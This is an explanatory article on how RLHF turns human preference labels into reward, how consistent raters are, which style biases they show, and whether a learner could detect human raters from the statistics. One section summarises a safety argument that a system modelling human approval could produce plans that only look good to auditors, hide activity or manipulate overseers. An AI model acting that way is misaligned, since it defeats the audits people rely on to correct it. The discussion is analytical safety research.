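# Statistical fingerprints of human raters in preference-based reward

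## How human preferences become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of action that earned more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. A good summary, or a graceful backflip by a simulated robot, is easier to recognise than to define. RLHF instead estimates a reward from people's choices between outputs. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, though its early uses were often in control problems, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

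The people who make the comparisons, called raters, contradict themselves, get tired, prefer some styles to others and come from particular places. All of this affects the data, as does what they know about summaries or backflips. Some of it may reach the trained system, which would then have, in principle, a clue that its reward comes from people, and perhaps a clue about what those people are like.

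### From two outputs to a label

A preference label is one recorded judgment, usually which of two outputs a rater prefers. In a typical interface for language models, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint to mark a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the mark to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

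Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, taking an average of three to five seconds per query. The training database stored each judgment as two clips and a weighting, which put all the weight on the preferred clip or split it evenly for a tie. The database excluded judgments of "cannot compare" and did not record the rater's name or the time of the judgment.

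*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each of which can serve as a label. Two raters shown the same comparison agreed 72.6% of the time.

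### From labels to a reward model

A few thousand labels cover only a tiny part of what a system might produce, so developers train a reward model on these labels to score any output. For language models, they usually build the reward model by replacing the last layer of an existing language model with one that outputs a single number.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The model sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

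P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary and adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices look as probable as possible. For each label the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

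loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

If the reward model scores the chosen output one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected output one point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the model is larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this is logistic regression on score differences.

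The formula makes simple assumptions about raters. It assumes that they are inconsistent only when two outputs have similar scores, and that all raters are inconsistent in the same way. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe a common fix in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. The fix multiplies the score difference by a reliability number for each rater, so that a careless rater's choice probabilities are closer to 50%. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

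Without such repairs, the reward model combines all the raters' preferences into one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against calling that score a neutral "human preference", because its content depends on who did the rating and how the method pools their answers. There is a little direct evidence that reward models reflect their particular raters. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of their own raters 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out raters 69.6%. The gap is small, so most of what the reward models learned was common to the whole pool.

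### From reward to the learner's updates

The learner is the system that trains on the reward. The raters may no longer be involved at this stage. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts with human rankings, while the reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The learner received a prompt and wrote an answer, the reward model returned one number, and the episode ended. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the learner slightly towards answers that had scored well.

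Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the learner's starting behaviour. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The learner then maximises

average reward − τ × (divergence from starting behaviour),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the ideal learner takes the starting probability of each output, multiplies it by exp(reward/τ), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The solution shows how a rater's taste can become a learner's habit. Suppose the reward model adds half a point to any answer with some feature that raters happen to like, and τ is 0.5. The odds of an answer with the feature, against an otherwise equal one without it, go up by a factor of 2.7. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the learner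 directly on the labels.)

In the Atari and robot experiments, labelling and learning happened at the same time, so the reward changed as new labels came in. The raters' behaviour visibly affected the results. A simulated robot called Hopper made irregular progress because one contractor did not follow the usual labelling schedule. In the driving game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking other cars, and the learner trained on their labels did better than the one the researchers trained on the game's real score.

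### Fingerprints and who could read them

A fingerprint is a statistical regularity in labels or reward that is more probable if humans produced them than if another source did. Other sources now include programs that read off a game score, proof checkers that accept or reject a derivation, and large language models that compare outputs in place of a person (LLM judges). Any of these may make errors or favor certain kinds of output. If an LLM judge would produce a regularity just as often as humans would, that regularity cannot distinguish human raters from LLM judges, even if it looks human.

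Christiano and colleagues trained some learners on human labels and others on labels from a program that knew the true score. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. They attributed the shortfall to possible rater error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling. Measuring the shortfall required learning curves from both kinds of training, and a single training run produces only one.

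Someone who holds the raw labels, with rater names and times attached, can read the raters' fingerprints most easily. A data vendor, for example, can check whether a rater gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, or whether answers at the end of a shift differ from those at the start.

A learner that receives only rewards has far less information about the raters. It never sees the compared pairs, the raters' names or the timing of their labels, and the reward model has already averaged many conflicting labels into one score. The Atari learners were close to this condition, since they saw only a game screen and received a predicted reward rescaled to a fixed average and spread. They are also the closest example in this early work of a domain-restricted system, which trains on a single subject, such as mathematics or a game, and is deliberately given no data about people.

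A learner whose earlier training covered people can learn more from the same rewards. InstructGPT began as a model of internet text, which contains many descriptions of bored, flattered and hurried people. If its reward rises with flattery, that training already provides an explanation. A game-playing learner might detect an equally strong pattern without any representation of people to connect it with.

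Background knowledge cannot restore information about the raters that the reward has lost, though. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, a quantity computed from the labels cannot carry more information about the raters than the labels do. A learner therefore cannot find anything about the raters in the rewards that the vendor could not find in the complete records.

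### How much evidence a label carries

We can illustrate how to measure such evidence with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A head is 1.2 times as probable if the coin is biased (0.6 against 0.5), and a tail is 0.8 times as probable (0.4 against 0.5). Multiplying these ratios over all the tosses gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood ratio, is a sum in which each head adds 0.18 and each tail subtracts 0.22. Seven heads in ten tosses give a total of 0.61, which is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds that the coin is biased by only 1.8.

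If the coin really is biased, each toss adds 0.020 on average. This average gain is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between what the two hypotheses predict for a toss. It leads to a rule of thumb for an observer who starts at even odds:

expected number of observations ≈ log(desired odds) / (divergence per observation).

Odds of 100 to 1 require a total of 4.6, so the observer needs about 230 tosses. Halving a small bias roughly quadruples the number of tosses needed. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time takes about 920, and one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 23,000.

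Each preference label corresponds to a toss. The robot experiments with human raters used 700 labels per task. If every label carried a 55-to-45 regularity that a machine source would lack, an observer who saw all 700 would typically reach odds of about 33 to 1 that the source was human. A learner could not expect to do better than that from the reward, however long it trained, because even a million rewards from one reward model all derive from the same 700 labels.

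The rule assumes that observations are independent, but labels often are not. Ouyang and colleagues found that pairs from a single ranking were so strongly correlated that their reward model overfitted when they treated each pair as a separate data point. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking therefore provide much less information than 36 independent judgments.

The choice of alternative to a human rater makes an even larger difference. Under the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, they pick the wrong clip in 5% of obvious cases. One such mistake is enough to rule out a program that never errs. If the program has a 1% error rate, an observer needs about 110 obvious cases to favor a human by 100 to 1. If its error rate is 5%, the divergence is zero, and no number of these labels can tell the two apart. An observer that doesn't know which program to expect has to rule out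 the closest imitation of a human it can think of.

### Why keep a learner ignorant of its raters

The wish for a learner that does not know about people comes from research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-level or greater ability. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case for it in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They use "human models" to mean models of human values based on what people say, do or approve of, as well as models that imitate other parts of human thinking. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a quick look, and human models capture the procedures.

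Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. If an AGI designs a transit system for a new city, its designers might test it on invented cities and find that the plans look sensible. If the system has a detailed model of transit and no model of people, a plan that looks good is decent evidence of a good plan. If it has a model of human approval, it may have found a plan that appeals to the designers, and a plan that merely looks good may be easier to produce than one that is good. The essay compares this to a student who prepares from past tests, whose score becomes a worse measure of knowledge of the subject as it rises. Some of the problem remains without human models, because designers who keep rejecting odd-looking versions also select for versions that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant think that pressure is weaker.

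They also worry about bugs. A mistake in a system built to solve puzzles seems less dreadful than a flipped sign in one that accurately models human preferences. A system that models people well can better hide its activity from them or exploit their oversights: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." And if a system pursues human values, outsiders can threaten those values to extort something from it. More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself have experiences that matter morally, and a system that predicts goal-directed beings might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think this last possibility adds only a small risk.

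Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. It is unclear how to use a superhuman theorem prover to create a better future if it has no model of what people want. Explicit task descriptions tend to leave out things people care about, and nobody knows how to automate writing good ones without modelling humans. Systems that copy parts of human thinking may also perform better, and even an abstract puzzle holds some information about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their case is decisive. They call for more practical work on safety without human models and suggest, for example, that a system trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to form such models than one trained on human text and video.

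Human ratings fit awkwardly into this programme. A reward model built from preference labels is a human model by the essay's definition, even if it sits outside the learner. A learner that trains on it is under pressure to please human judges whether or not it knows what a judge is, so some of the independence that makes an audit valuable is lost from the start. Ignorance of humans might still protect against deliberate manipulation, which requires some idea that there is someone to manipulate. That protection lasts only as long as the ignorance does, and Paul Christiano objected in 2021 to relying on information about humans staying hidden. For a system that trains only on theorems or board positions, with people supplying the reward, we therefore need to know whether the learner could tell that humans are there and, if so, what it could learn about them.

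## Inconsistency in human choices

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that this happens even when their tastes have not systematically changed, and attributed it to momentary fluctuation in how they evaluate the options. He therefore defined a person as preferring x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these fluctuations are most likely to change a choice when the options are close in value, as with two decent summaries.

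Reward models already allow for random error of this kind. Psychologists and political scientists have found other inconsistencies that do not fit the formula, and these look like better candidates for a human fingerprint.

### Choices that go in a circle

Tversky imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. The employer picks the brighter of two applicants if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise picks the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because each pair's scores differ by only two points and the employer goes by experience. But the employer prefers the third to the first, because their scores differ by four points.

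To produce such circles in real choices, Tversky offered students five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance slightly and cut the prize by 25 cents. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences in odds harder to judge than differences in prize money. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session, and Tversky kept the eight whose choices showed signs of a circle. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

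The first student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds 85% of the time when choosing between the two ends of the series. The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce this pattern. Under the model, the score differences from the four neighbouring choices add up to a 5.95-point lead for the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 gamble, so the $5.00 gamble should win 99.7% of the time, but it won only 15%. For five of the eight students, a statistical test rejected transitivity, the rule that someone who usually prefers x to y and y to z must usually prefer x to z. When Tversky explained the rule, the students were almost certain that their choices had obeyed it.

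Later researchers disputed the result. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Random errors may also line up to form an apparent circle, a problem that Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) say frustrated earlier research. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences was still lacking. Tversky claimed only that the right materials can produce circles. Of 36 other students, 13 met his criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he made the steps in probability larger.

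Circular preferences would therefore be a weak fingerprint of human raters, even for someone who has the raw labels. A program that reads off a game score would produce them only by error, but one that followed the employer's rule would produce them more reliably than any student. A standard reward model trained on the labels could not represent them, because it gives each output a single number, and a ranking by numbers cannot be circular.

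### Answers without an opinion behind them

A rater may also choose without having any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this often happens in RLHF data. They start from a 1964 study of American voters by the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared the same people's answers to the same policy questions over several years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

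Converse found that these people's first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If they had simply been changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted the third better. He concluded that the public contained one group with fixed opinions and another that answered more or less at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. If it also explained the 13-in-20 figure, only about 30% of people would hold an opinion on a typical question, and half of the others would repeat their answer by chance. Converse called the second group's answers non-attitudes in a 1970 essay, according to the encyclopedia entry *Philip Converse*.

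Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The wording of the question can change a constructed preference. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate. The form of the question can change it too, since people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher rating. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference carries some information. Someone who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it.

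Asking raters the same question again can miss differences in how they interpret it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while rating different things.

### Looking for inconsistency in two datasets

Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so nobody can check whether the raters would answer the same way again. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets in which the same person rated similar material more than once. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 people who talked to language models and scored the answers, and links each rating to a pseudonymous ID. Participants used a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150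 prompts from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues identified similar prompts by using a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then comparing the lists by cosine similarity, which equals 1 for identical texts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted an inconsistency whenever one person's scores for a similar pair differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

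Neither percentage cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the similarity test compared prompts, and a person who gives different scores to two different answers is doing what the study asked. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, the same 0.9 threshold applied to 43,933 pairs gives a rate of 54.9%. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues generated variants of each request at eleven levels of harm, so two similar prompts may well deserve different scores. Roughly 106 of the 240 inconsistencies ran in the direction the researchers expected, by the definitions in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix.

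The best evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. One person said "Hello" to a model and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases using criteria such as content type, answer quality and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Four cases (9%) looked like confusion or inattention, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the prompt. They classed the last case (2%) as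 a genuine but unsettled view.

This classification is the researchers' own reading, and they acknowledge that others might sort the borderline cases differently. It is also partly circular, since they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might hold about a greeting. They classified none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content this way, which fits poorly with the paper's warning that missing preferences are a special problem for value judgments. Because the researchers selected only cases with large differences, these 44 cannot show how often people are inconsistent when they rate the same thing again.

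Some of the 44 may be cases where a participant scored identical answers side by side, rather than at different times. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants scored two answers at a time from a single model (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*), and the model could have produced the same text twice. Giving one answer 100 and the other 50 would still be odd, but it wouldn't show whether opinions last.

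For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to two differently worded prompts. All 673 comparisons came from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 70.8% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. On the other four pairs, people rated the prompt judged less harmful more than 15 points above the other in 7.9% of comparisons.

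In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, giving the first 100 and the second 0. But the average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the second mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, so the raters may have noticed a real difference that the researcher did not. In a small follow-up survey, about 13% of participants (two out of 15) rated reworded material inconsistently.

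### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in harm ratings does not cancel out across many raters, as purely random errors tend to, because less consistent raters also see less harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A result near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole set. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half.

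However, this ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so someone who separates them carefully will have a higher ratio than someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95. The careful rater will probably also give lower ratings on average. The 13.2-point gap could therefore come from differences in how finely people distinguish between prompts, even if all the raters are reliable.

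Filtering out inconsistent raters also changes group verdicts less than Ghafouri and colleagues report. They write in their abstract that it shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves. Removing the inconsistent half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation behind this figure, panels of five raters voted on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line. Panels of consistent raters disagreed with panels from the whole pool on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters disagreed with them on 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 18.7%, but filtering out the inconsistent raters accounts for only the 17, or 11%.

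An 11% change would still matter to someone training a safety filter, though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and personality explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Even if a learner could detect inconsistent raters, it would therefore learn very little about these traits from their inconsistency.

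### Objections

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that richer noise models, such as ones that give each rater and each item its own error rate, could account for all of this. They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. In their view, developers should discard non-attitudes but respond to constructed preferences by asking better questions. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to errors that lean towards leniency, although this depends on the doubtful ratio. Their first reply is a good one for developers, but it does not help an observer who wants to detect humans, because a 50–50 split looks the same whether the rater is torn, has no opinion or is a machine choosing at random.

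Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. The second reason is weak, since people are especially likely to skim some content, such as greetings, and their attention can also fade over a working session.

Others might doubt that the findings matter, because current training works well and small errors average out. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that systematic errors need not average out, but they agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in larger datasets or how much it affects trained models. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since they estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling project.

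Human feedback may also become less important as developers turn to rewards that a program can verify. Ghafouri and colleagues leave this possibility open but note that safety training and personalisation still rely on human judgments. If a proof checker supplied the whole reward for a mathematics system, there would be no raters to detect.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

Many datasets without repeats still show how often two raters agree. In the InstructGPT project of 2022, raters agreed 72.6% of the time. Newer figures are similar. *HREF* (2024) reports human agreement between 59.5% and 74.3% across different kinds of instruction. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement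 between people on 300 samples, and over 90% between language models.

Individual raters can be more reliable than an agreement rate of 72.6% suggests. If all raters shared the same preferences and every comparison were equally hard, this rate would mean that each rater picked the better output about 84% of the time, since two raters agree when both are right (0.84 × 0.84) or both are wrong (0.16 × 0.16). Some disagreement comes from stable differences between people, so a rater's own error rate may be lower than 16%.

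Agreement also depends on the subject. The experts who judged research reports agreed more about law and about science and technology than about the arts or daily life. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts, where 1 is perfect. Raters who judge a domain-restricted system's proofs or game moves would probably be relatively consistent, because these more often have a right answer. They would therefore leave fewer errors for an observer to find.

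A more direct test of consistency is to give people the same item twice. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person and the language model GPT-4o each labelled the topics of the same news texts twice. On a reliability scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the person scored about 0.80 and the model 0.93. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), another language model labelled 1,000 items twice and scored 0.99.

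*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares an expert reader with language models at dividing three Sumerian myths into segments and labelling each segment's role in the story. The reader did the task twice, months apart, and cut the texts in much the same places both times, but often started a given label one step earlier or later. Repeated runs of the language models started their labels in the same places. Shvets suggests using this difference to check whether supposedly human labels came from a machine, although the human pattern comes from a single reader.

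People are sometimes more consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged the similarity of pairs of responses and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. When Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play individual PRISM participants, it matched those participants' judgments far less well than their own consistency would allow.

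### Where the mistakes fall

Too much consistency may therefore suggest a machine, but anyone can make a machine less consistent by adding errors. A better test is which comparisons the rater gets wrong. Suppose half of all comparisons have a score gap of 2 and the other half a gap of 0.2. A Bradley–Terry rater picks the worse output in 12% of the first group and 45% of the second, or 28% overall. A machine that flips 28% of otherwise correct labels at random has the same overall accuracy, but its error rate is about 28% in both groups.

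| | Gap of 2 | Gap of 0.2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater's errors | 12% | 45% | 28% |
| Flipping machine's errors | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Rater gives the same answer twice | 79% | 50% | 65% |
| Flipping machine gives the same answer twice | 59% | 59% | 59% |

With enough labels, an observer who knows the right answers can tell the two apart by their errors. An observer who doesn't know them can use repeated questions instead, as the lower half of the table shows. The difference remains if the rater also answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. The error rates then become 16% and 46%.

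A learner is in a worse position because it can observe the gaps through its rewards but has no correct values to compare them with. A reward model trained on many of the rater's labels would recover gaps of about 2 and 0.2, while one trained on the flipping machine's labels would give both pairs a gap of 0.92.

Even a perfect view of the errors would not identify a human. Suppose a machine scores both outputs and then chooses between them at random, using a softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities:

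P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the Bradley–Terry model again. This machine errs 12% of the time at a gap of 2 and 45% of the time at a gap of 0.2, the same rates as the rater. Mistakes that cluster on close calls are evidence of noisy comparison, which can come from a person or from an LLM judge that samples its answers.

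## Preferences for length, style and agreement

Besides making random mistakes, raters have consistent preferences. They tend to choose answers that are longer, use headings and lists, sound confident, or agree with them. The reward is more likely to reflect a preference that most raters share than one rater's mistakes.

### Length and formatting

Much of the evidence on length and formatting comes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site uses the votes to give each model a Bradley–Terry score. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the site added a term for style:

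P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d))).

Here s(A) is the score of the model that wrote answer A, d is the difference between the two answers on a style feature, and γ measures how strongly votes depend on that difference. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the model scores and γ together.

LMSYS divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length, since 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) change a 20-token answer far more than a 500-token one. They then rescaled each feature so that the γ values could be compared. Length had a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one rescaled unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning against an equally strong model from 50% to 56%.

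Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The estimates also depend on which other features the formula includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists (γ) rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for length, or for whatever makes good answers long.

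Voters can have good reasons to choose longer answers. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer than a bare result, and it may also be better. LMSYS acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. The formula holds each model's average quality fixed, but not the quality of each answer. If a model's longer answers also tend to be its better ones, γ includes some of the effect of that extra quality. A cleaner test would compare answers that differ only in length, but these are hard to write because extra words usually add content or dilute what is there.

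### Tastes that change with the setting

LMSYS had to choose in advance which features to measure, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found them automatically. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracted one embedding from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represented each difference using 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", after reading five pairs in which the feature was strong, and a smaller model tested the description on 300 other pairs. The researchers then estimated how well each feature predicted the labels, holding the difference in word count fixed.

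They applied this method to seven datasets and found that a few features accounted for most of what could be predicted about preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average and a reward model trained on the labels scored 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) used a different automatic method and found that its features predicted preferences about as accurately as features chosen by experts.

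Such a regression shows only that a feature is correlated with winning. For one dataset, Movva and colleagues also compared the features with raters' written explanations. At least one of the four active features matched the rater's explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. Some of the features therefore probably influenced raters, though a reward model can learn a feature that predicts the labels even if the feature didn't influence them.

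Raters in all the main datasets favoured direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset. The table shows some of the largest effects, measured as changes in an answer's win rate with length held equal.

| Dataset | Favoured | Disfavoured |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19 points) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
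| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone (+9) | Definitive opinions (−8) |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answers (+8) | |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Emphasis on sustainability (−34) |

Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Informality helped on LMArena but had the largest negative effect of any feature compared in PRISM. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, while Community Alignment raters disfavoured it. Someone who learned human preferences from HH-RLHF would therefore count the Reddit labels as evidence that the raters were not human.

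Some of these reversals probably come from the task. The Reddit labels compare upvotes on comments, and people who read comments for amusement may upvote a joke that a paid rater would mark down. A learner would also be wrong to infer from the effect of sustainability in Community Alignment that the raters were hostile to environmentalism. Three-quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues concluded from the examples that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts.

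The choice of answers also limits what labels can show, because they can't reveal a preference for a feature that never differs between the two outputs. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instructions, but PRISM took its answers from 21 models, which often differed in tone and in whether they would discuss a topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its labels contain more information about values and less about tone.

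### Confidence and cheerfulness

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty, and hid these instructions from the raters. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the answers' quality, marked their errors and judged their assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

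Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked errors more often in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral, but carelessness alone would not explain why the crowdworkers' error estimates rose for cautious answers while the researchers' fell.

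Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether confidence makes answers seem good or good answers seem confident. Their results also show that an overall impression can affect specific judgments. Crowdworkers who saw an answer to a different prompt correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which the mismatch should not have affected.

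Raters do not always prefer confident answers. Reddit users favoured unqualified answers, but PRISM's raters, whom the researchers had encouraged to discuss contentious topics, disfavoured definitive opinions. They also disliked answers that declined to express any view (−14 points). The topic may matter here, since a confident opinion on abortion is a different kind of claim from a confident hotel recommendation.

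On LMArena, a cheerful tone has a small effect on votes. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the tone of answers to the style formula. Very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029, neutral ones −0.026 and negative ones −0.043, all far smaller in magnitude than the 0.238 for length. In the raw votes, however, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that some visitors had asked the model to insult them.

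### Agreement with the user

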